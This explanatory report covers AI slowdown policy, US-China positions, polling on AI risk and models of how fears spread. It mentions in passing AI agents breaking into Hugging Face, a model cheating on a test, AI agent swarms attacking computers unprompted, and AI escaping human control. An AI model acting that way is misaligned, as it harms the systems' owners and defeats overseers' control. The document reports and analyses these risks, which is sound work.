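Suppose the leaders are *L* months ahead and both sides have been progressing equally fast. The leaders then slow to a fraction *s* of their old speed. If the outsiders keep their pace, the lead shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month and lasts

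*T* = *L*/(1 − *s*).

Now suppose that a share *k* of the outsiders' progress comes from copying the leaders, and that this share slows down when the leaders do. The outsiders' speed falls to (1 − *k*) + *k*·*s*, and the lead lasts

*T* = *L*/((1 − *k*)(1 − *s*)).

The table shows how long the leaders could move at half speed before the outsiders drew level.

| Lead at the start | Outsiders keep their pace | Half of outsiders' progress is copied |
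|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't give more total time for safety work. Over *T* months the leaders put off (1 − *s*)·*T* months of progress, which always equals *L*/(1 − *k*). A six-month lead therefore gives six extra months without copying and 12 if half of the outsiders' progress comes from copying, whether the leaders slow down slightly or stop completely.

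The copying column is probably too optimistic, because outsiders could go on learning from models the leaders had already released, so their progress wouldn't slow immediately. One common method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but falls far short of fully explaining the model, and that its large size explains many of its gains. Developers also copy from published research, and nobody has measured how much this and distillation contribute together.

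Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. With a lead of three to six months, American companies could not gain that much by agreeing among themselves to slow down, unless at least half of the outsiders' progress came from copying them. Otherwise, the outsiders would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because they lacked chips. If a chip shortage held the outsiders to 80 percent of their old speed, the American companies could also slow to 80 percent and keep their lead indefinitely. If the American companies slowed to half speed instead, a six-month lead would last 20 months, compared with 12 if the outsiders did not slow down.

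Short delays give up much less of the American lead. If all the American companies had stopped completely for six weeks, the 93-day gap would have shrunk to 51 days at worst. Anthropic's six-week delay reduces the lead by less than six weeks, because its research continues and its American rivals haven't stopped.

### Washington's position

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's first essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the American lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

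His own figure weakens his case, because a one-year lead would allow two years of development at half speed before China caught up, even if China copied nothing. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that the West could follow Amodei's plan and stay dominant because China is too far behind. A short lead is a better reason to fear slowing down, and others in the administration have made that argument. In July the White House adviser David Sacks argued that Kimi K3 showed the country must not let excessive regulation slow it down, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

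Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that attackers use Chinese models and that America's best protection is for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. The limited release of Mythos gives this argument some support, since it gave defenders a head start. But Bessent went too far when he said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

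Trump has softened a little since September. After meeting Xi again in November, he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, though not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

The government also tries to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy is the H200, and they need a licence for it. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted their use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has calculated that if looser rules allowed three million H200s to be exported to China in 2026, the country would gain more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

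Chinese commentators reply that such restrictions only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent himself gave some support to this claim when he said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The controls may therefore delay China now but become less effective later, which would make them more useful for a slowdown in the next two years than for one in the 2030s.

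### Beijing's position

In the same essay, Amodei asked China to cooperate on pacing and called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" to the world. He also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

China responded mainly to the restrictions. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). China's suspicion is understandable, because if both countries slow down while one also denies the other chips, the country withholding the chips keeps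 its lead and may extend it.

But Chinese officials have also warned about losing control of AI. In 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that listed the risk that future systems might seek power and compete with people for control. Xi told Trump in September that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). A government can fear this and still refuse to slow down, as American companies have done. Xi's statement does suggest that an American negotiator wouldn't have to persuade Beijing that the danger exists.

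### What the autumn summits agreed

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, China and the United States set up a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes both agreements in a single paragraph. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) uses nearly the same words.

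An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers on its own initiative, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, and Trump said he wasn't "looking to open it up" to China while America led.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails". China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the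 military understanding would work or who would check it. The governments would still have to settle which military actions count as "major" and how much a person must do to be "involved".

The understanding extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes this as the first such statement from China. On Amodei's ladder of possible agreements, the military understanding is closest to the bottom rung, a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses. The governments announced nothing on testing models before release or on limiting recursive self-improvement.

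### "If we stop, China wins"

This argument is strongest against a long halt by American companies alone. If their lead is six months and Chinese developers keep their pace, the Chinese developers catch up after six months, and the companies that stopped can no longer influence how anyone builds the most capable models. Amodei accepts the argument this far and calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Recursive self-improvement would make losing the lead more serious, because whoever had the best AI researchers could pull further ahead each month.

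The argument is weaker against a slowdown shorter than the US lead over China. Amodei thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. Racing also helps China to the extent that its developers copy American models, since every advance gives them something new to copy.

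It also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. A system that escapes human control isn't safe just because an American company built it. A country that thinks such a loss of control is likely should prefer a joint slowdown to winning, although it may still race if it expects the other side to.

Talk of a race can strengthen that expectation. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such language is dangerous even when no race exists. It can make people too fearful for careful debate and persuade other countries that they must race too. A real race would then tempt developers to cut corners on safety.

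Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own forces to match.

In an assurance game, consider a country that will hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will too. If it started at 60 percent but fell to 40 after the rival's president promised never to slow down, it would race. The rival would then take this as proof that the country had been racing all along.

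But language is only part of the problem. The Chinese government would resent the chip controls even if no American used the word "race", and friendlier speeches wouldn't give either country a way to check whether the other had slowed down. Chinese developers might also refuse to slow down whatever the US offered, because they also compete with one another for customers.

Nobody knows whether China would refuse a limit that bound both countries, because neither government has publicly offered one. The US government could find out by proposing that developers in both countries wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one. It could require American companies to wait only if Chinese companies did too, so the United States would lose none of its lead if China refused.

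## What the public thinks about AI risk, and how polls measure it

In September 2026, Trump refused to slow AI down, but most Americans told pollsters it was moving too fast. Such polls give politicians some idea of how voters would react to limits on AI. They can also be misleading, because many people have hardly thought about the question before a pollster asks it, and changing the answer options can change which view gets a majority.

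### The polls of autumn 2026

YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Most preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI would harm people on its own, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

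From 9 to 13 October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about particular dangers of AI for ABC News and The Washington Post. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reprints ABC's account. The share who saw a "high risk" was 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent for the loss of many jobs, 62 percent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 33 percent for human extinction. More people called AI bad for society (57 percent) than bad for them personally (49 percent).

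The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most about 98/√*n* points, or 2.1 for a sample this size. The poll's margin is wider mainly because pollsters count some people's answers more heavily than others' to match the whole population, which makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140. The margin covers only chance differences in who ends up in the sample. It doesn't measure how the result would change with another question.

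### How many Americans fear extinction?

ABC's 33 percent looks much lower than the result of a poll of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Politico wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day," according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the 63 percent: 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

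The first two answers add up to 37 percent, which is close to ABC's figure. Politico gets a majority only by including "moderate". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, also reaches its headline figure, 73 percent concerned about a threat to human survival, by combining the 38 percent who are very concerned with the 35 percent who are only somewhat concerned. The three results are fairly close, and suggest that a bit over a third of Americans take the danger very seriously. Whether "most Americans" fear extinction depends on whether one counts people who gave middle answers such as "moderate" or "somewhat concerned".

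Respondents may also hold some of these views loosely. In an October 2025 YouGov survey reported by Android Central (2025), 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and most also thought it would destroy humanity one day. The two beliefs can be consistent, since AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but probably few respondents had reasoned this through.

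### Concern since 2021

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentages who are more concerned:

| Year | All adults | Under 30 | 50 to 64 |
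|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

The 2021 question also described what AI programs do, according to the topline from Pew Research Center (2026), so strictly comparable results start in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern rose by 14 points in the following eight months and has stayed at that level overall. But since 2023, people under 30 have become much more worried, while those aged 50 to 64 have become less worried.

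The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Pew found no such dip, possibly because it asks about people's feelings, while Gallup asks them to judge AI's effects. Both found that negative views have recently risen most sharply among young people. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025, 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier.

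Pew's latest survey ended in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pollsters have repeated two questions that are useful for measuring what changed afterwards.

Since March, Ipsos has been asking people in polls for Reuters whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who thought so rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest yet, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the September poll had only 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, a change of less than 4 points could easily be chance. Both polls were also taken after the break-in.

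Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent thought so in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, 53 percent did. On this measure, opinion had become more negative before the summer, and neither the break-in nor the executives' warnings made it more so.

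Both questions are about AI's effects in general, so fear of losing control of AI could have grown without showing up in them. Politico's 63 percent is close to the figure in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), but this may be a coincidence, because the 2023 poll was about a threat to civilization and had different answer choices. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that this fear has hardly changed in three years.

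### Party and age

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but the difference had disappeared by June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In newer polls, including one by YouGov (2026) for The Economist, Democrats are more worried than Republicans.

| Percentage who gave this answer | Democrats | Republicans |
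|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2025) | 51 | 50 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71 | 66 |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76 | 54 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC, October 2026) | 40 | 24 |
| Government is doing too little to regulate AI (ABC, October 2026) | 80 | 54 |

The gap seems to have widened over the summer, perhaps because Trump dismissed the warnings, but the pollsters and questions differ from row to row. Most Republicans still think AI is moving too fast and want more regulation.

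Young adults use AI more than older people do, but they like it less. In ABC's poll, 65 percent of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. The evidence conflicts on whether younger people are more concerned about the speed of AI. YouGov found in the spring that adults under 45 were somewhat more content with the speed than older adults, whereas AP-NORC found in September that people under 30 were more concerned about it than people over 60.

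### Other countries are less gloomy

Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In a nine-country survey discussed in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35 percent of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 percent of respondents were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. Men were more positive than women in all nine countries.

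Yet these differences nearly disappear when pollsters ask about a pause. Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries the same questions. Support for a pause ranged only from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, with the United States in between, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Majorities in all six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Europeans seem less convinced than Americans that AI is doing harm now, but about as willing to delay more powerful versions of it.

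### The public and AI researchers

In 2024 Pew asked roughly 1,000 American AI experts, mostly people who had presented work at AI conferences, its question about concern and excitement. Only 15 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of the public that year. Thirty-nine percent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64 percent of the public. The two groups agreed much more about regulation, with a little over half of each worried that the government would do too little.

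Fears of extinction are harder to compare, because even specialists' estimates depend on how a question describes the danger. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked one group for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked another group about the same outcome arising from people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first.

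In the American polls of autumn 2026, respondents rated risk in words instead of probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might call the risk "moderate", or might call it "high" because the outcome is so terrible. The public clearly expects less good from AI than researchers did in 2024, but these surveys can't show which group is more afraid of extinction.

### Pause, slow down or beat China

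Politico's poll asked people to choose between two positions: that AI is already good enough and its developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that they should continue for the sake of the benefits. Among Americans, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Excluding the undecided, the split was 61 percent to 39.

A Quinnipiac poll later the same month asked people to choose among four positions. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the earlier poll, a clear majority of people with an opinion had supported a pause.

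The results probably differ because Politico had no answer for people who want AI to move more slowly without stopping, so these people had to pick whichever option seemed closer. If the 30 percent who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll would all have picked Politico's pause, the other 18 points of support for a pause probably came from the 47 percent who wanted to slow down, or about four in ten of them. A campaigner for a pause could accurately cite Politico's poll, and an opponent could accurately cite Quinnipiac's. Both polls found that few Americans want to continue at full speed.

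Polls are also harder to compare when only one reports a "not sure" group. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of people surveyed in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly and 16 percent chose "not sure". AP-NORC found almost the same level of concern in September, at 64 percent, but its published results have no "not sure" group. The two figures therefore don't show whether concern about pace rose, fell or stayed the same.

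The answers about China are harder to reconcile. CBS found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. When Ipsos made people choose, 73 percent said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent said the opposite. If both polls are right, at least 23 percent of Americans (50 + 73 − 100), and probably many more, think the country must develop AI faster than China but consider safety more important than staying ahead.

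A person can, without contradiction, want the United States to stay ahead and also want it to use part of its lead for safety, or want both countries to slow down together. In 2025, Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI weapons similarly depended on whether other nations had developed them first. But some people would give up one aim for the other. Nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States should not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Support for slowing down is high in polls partly because the questions rarely mention the tradeoffs.

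### A serious danger, but a low priority

Polls that give people a list of dangers measure their reactions to that list. In open-ended surveys, where people answer in their own words, everyday dangers are more prominent. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* found that the most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. Respondents to Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* often mentioned fake content and people losing the ability to think for themselves.

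Chapman University included AI in its annual survey of American fears for the first time in April 2026. Harm to politics from AI ranked third, with 52 percent afraid or very afraid of it, and harm to the economy ranked seventh, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Americans may have had these fears for years, but the survey could not rank them until Chapman asked about them.

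The clearest evidence that voters give AI a low priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, described in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Of those polled, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2 percent did both.

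It is too harsh to say that the rest "don't care." Two issues is a short list, and someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably rank prices above a danger that seems distant and beyond their control. The poll also came before the summer's events, so AI may rank higher now. But a politician who reads that 64 percent of Americans think AI is moving too fast should also know how few of them, at least in June, put it near the top of their concerns. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, expects opinion to move quickly if the danger stops being theoretical. He compares it to abortion, where it was hard to tell from polls how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

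## How beliefs about AI risk spread from person to person

Most people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast have no way to check how dangerous it is. They judge partly by how dangerous it feels and partly by how other people seem to be reacting. As a result, public opinion can stay calm for years and then change within weeks, even if the danger stays the same.

### How one person judges an unfamiliar danger

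In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new each one was and how well people could control it. Two dimensions, dread and the unknown, accounted for most of the differences, as Slovic described in *Perception of risk* (1987). A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. It scores high on the unknown if it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood, or if its harm is delayed. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts judged risk mostly by expected deaths.

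Different AI risks fall at different points on this map. A chatbot's wrong answer is familiar and rarely causes dread. An AI system that escaped human control would be new, hard to detect and possibly fatal to everyone, which should put it close to nuclear power. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* adds that people fear new technologies partly because nobody can yet answer their questions about them.

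*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-item questionnaire about robots and identifies four components of perceived danger: people's emotional state, how physically vulnerable they feel, how ominous the robot seems and how mentally ready they are to deal with it. Ominousness is close to Slovic's concept of dread. Physical vulnerability matters much less for software, since someone can feel safe beside a laptop and still fear what AI will do to the world.

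*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans to rate eight worries about AI from 1 to 7. People who rated one worry highly tended to rate the others highly too. The reliability score of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two worries. People may therefore have a general unease about AI that affects how they see each danger, though some of the correlation could come from people who tend to pick high numbers. Older research found a similar pattern across technologies, with people who feel threatened by one tending to fear others too. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) starts from that research, groups respondents to a Pew survey by their mix of hopes and fears about AI, and tests whether the groups also differ in their concerns about road safety.

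These studies didn't ask people to rate AI alongside older hazards on Slovic's own scales, so placing AI near nuclear power is an inference from its features. Slovic's dimensions also explain average ratings of hazards better than they explain why people disagree about the same hazard. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg calculated that they account for only about a fifth of the differences between individuals.

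People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Story of Availability Campaigns* (2009) lists vividness, recency and frequency as the qualities that make an event easy to recall. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so people who try to think of one will come up with either nothing or a scene from a film. Either way, they learn nothing about real AI systems, and they may feel too safe if nothing comes to mind or too frightened if they remember a film.

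Strong feelings can also make people pay less attention to probabilities. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report that when they vividly described a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, people would pay about the same to remove it even if the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted about the same payment to accept a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock as a shock that was certain. But Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, notes that people who ignore probabilities may also treat a substantial risk as if it were zero.

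This matters for AI because the right choice can depend on the size of the probability. In the race model where doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a company should build alone at a 5 percent risk of doom but prefer a joint pause at 15 percent. Someone who feels equally afraid, or equally unconcerned, at both numbers can't tell these situations apart.

### Silence in a smoke-filled room

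In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two strangers whom the researchers had told to ignore it.

The researchers also tested eight groups of three students who knew nothing about the experiment. In five of the groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student had behaved as students did when alone, someone would have reported it in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³).

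Afterwards, the students who had stayed put said they hadn't thought it was a fire. They suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning and even a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others, according to a passage quoted by Grace (2021). This is a problem for surveys of opinions about AI, because people who are calm because those around them are calm may sincerely report that they reached their view on their own.

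FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes two explanations that Latané and Darley gave for this kind of inaction. Each person in a group may assume that somebody else will deal with the problem (diffusion of responsibility), or people who are unsure what is happening may hold back because the others are passive (social inhibition). A closely related idea is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but stay silent because each believes the others don't share it. In the smoke-filled room, each student tries to look calm while checking the others, who also look calm.

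The best way to get people to speak up depends on which explanation is right. If people worry about AI but think they are alone, publishing a poll could help. If they assume that a regulator is handling the risk, the same poll would do little, and they would need to learn that no regulator is handling it.

Evidence from real emergencies is more encouraging. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90 percent of the time. Someone was most likely to help when the crowd was largest. This doesn't quite contradict Latané and Darley, since a large crowd can make each person less likely to act but make it more likely that someone does. If ten bystanders each have a 20 percent chance of stepping in, at least one will do so 89 percent of the time.

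A fight is also easy to recognise, whereas the students could tell themselves that the smoke was steam. Signs of danger from AI are usually ambiguous, like the smoke. When a model cheats on a test, for example, one observer sees an early form of loss of control and another sees a software bug.

Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) reported that 66 to 80 percent of Americans supported major climate policies, but that Americans on average estimated that support at only 37 to 43 percent. A pollster could test for pluralistic ignorance about AI in the same way, by asking people whether they want AI to slow down and what share of others they think would agree. Pollsters usually ask only the first question, but the published results may still have weakened any pluralistic ignorance among the public, since anyone who saw the headlines in September 2026 knows that worry about AI is common.

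### Will there be a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, built on the smoke experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He observed that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false, yet people leave when they hear one. He thinks they leave because an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it is acceptable to leave and knows that everybody else knows it too, so nobody has to look foolish.

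Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning no clear signal that makes it socially acceptable to react to the danger. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. AI milestones are also ambiguous. People once thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion, but when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. A sceptic can likewise say of any later milestone that the task was easier than it had seemed.

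Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant were relying on any real model of progress. After most of a conference panel had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. In a survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people within 44 years when asked about every task, but within 121 years when asked about every occupation. Yudkowsky concluded that people should act on early signs of danger, because everyone would never agree that it was time.

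Katja Grace, who has led several such surveys, agreed in her 2021 reply that people are embarrassed to look afraid, but she did not accept that they are waiting for an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in a group stayed in their seats even though a real fire alarm was ringing. She suspects that when people do leave, it is often because someone in authority insists or the noise is unbearable.

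Grace also pointed to dangers that societies took seriously without any single alarm, such as the hole in the ozone layer and early experiments with recombinant DNA. A few people worried first and looked into the danger, others heard them and became a little more worried, and concern gradually grew. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She also questioned whether groups are the ones who get it wrong, since a person alone may overreact and a group may be right to calm them down.

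A commenter on her essay, titled *Beyond fire alarms* on LessWrong, replied that the lack of alarms for most dangers is itself bad news. Creating common knowledge takes effort, and for most risks nobody has made that effort.

Events since then partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has passed milestones once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including Go, the Turing test and driving cars, without general agreement that AGI was near. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax even after several company leaders had backed slower development. Both of these fit Yudkowsky's view that people would keep disputing the signs. But Americans' concern rose in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and people who work in AI later signed a petition about the pace of AI development. That looks more like Grace's gradual escalation than like a room of people sitting still.

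Gradual escalation may not be enough if there is little time. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to protect it thirteen years later. But Amodei worried about what swarms of AI agents might do within six to twelve months.

Grace suggests shortening the delay by writing cautious rules long before an emergency. People who write rules that early don't look frightened, and those who follow them later can say they are only obeying the rules. The capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November could work this way, provided someone sets the numbers before a model gets close to them. An engineer who wanted to stop training could then cite the threshold instead of having to justify their own unease.

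### Why silence can end suddenly

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a small difference between two crowds can lead to very different outcomes. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to speaking out.

Imagine 100 employees of an AI company who are all uneasy about its next model. One has a threshold of 0, meaning she will object publicly even if nobody else does. Another will object once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The first person's objection prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and eventually all 100 object.

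If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to speak. A journalist would probably describe the first company as in revolt and the second as having one disgruntled employee, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have spoken by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

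*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when this share no longer changes. Thresholds that follow a bell curve can produce equally sharp jumps. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, about four people in 100 end up speaking. With the same average and a standard deviation of 13, nearly all of them do. An outsider who knew only the average employee's opinion could not predict which would happen.

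This gives some support to Lakshya Jain's expectation that American opinion on AI could move quickly. It also shows why we can't predict the timing from polls, which may record what people think but rarely how many others each person would need to see act first. A public resignation such as Jacob Coxon's might lead many others to act, or nobody might follow.

The same arithmetic applies to companies. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if all its rivals did gave it the highest possible threshold.

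Granovetter didn't test his model on real crowds, as Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out. They also questioned his assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their version, a person with threshold *T* acts with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *L* is the percentage of the group already acting and *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, one of their settings, an employee whose threshold is 2 has a 45 percent chance of speaking when only one person has. The second company has two such employees, so there is a 70 percent chance that at least one of them speaks at the next step, and the protest can get past the gap.

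A little randomness therefore makes the outcome depend less on one missing person. It can also start a protest in a group where nobody has a threshold of 0, because somebody may speak by chance. If real people are this unpredictable, Granovetter's example exaggerates how fragile a movement is. But Macy and Evtushenko assumed the amount of randomness in their simulations, so it can't be applied to an AI company's staff.

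### Copying other people's conclusions

People in the threshold model may already know what they think, but people in an information cascade are unsure and use other people's conclusions as evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can lead reasonable people to agree on something false.

Suppose AI really is dangerous, but people start out thinking it equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each person looks into it a little and forms a private impression that has a 70 percent chance of being right. They then announce their conclusions one at a time, and each person hears the earlier conclusions but not the reasons for them.

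Ann goes first and states her impression, so Bob can tell what it was. If his own impression matches hers, he says the same. If it doesn't, the two cancel out, and he tosses a coin to decide what to say.

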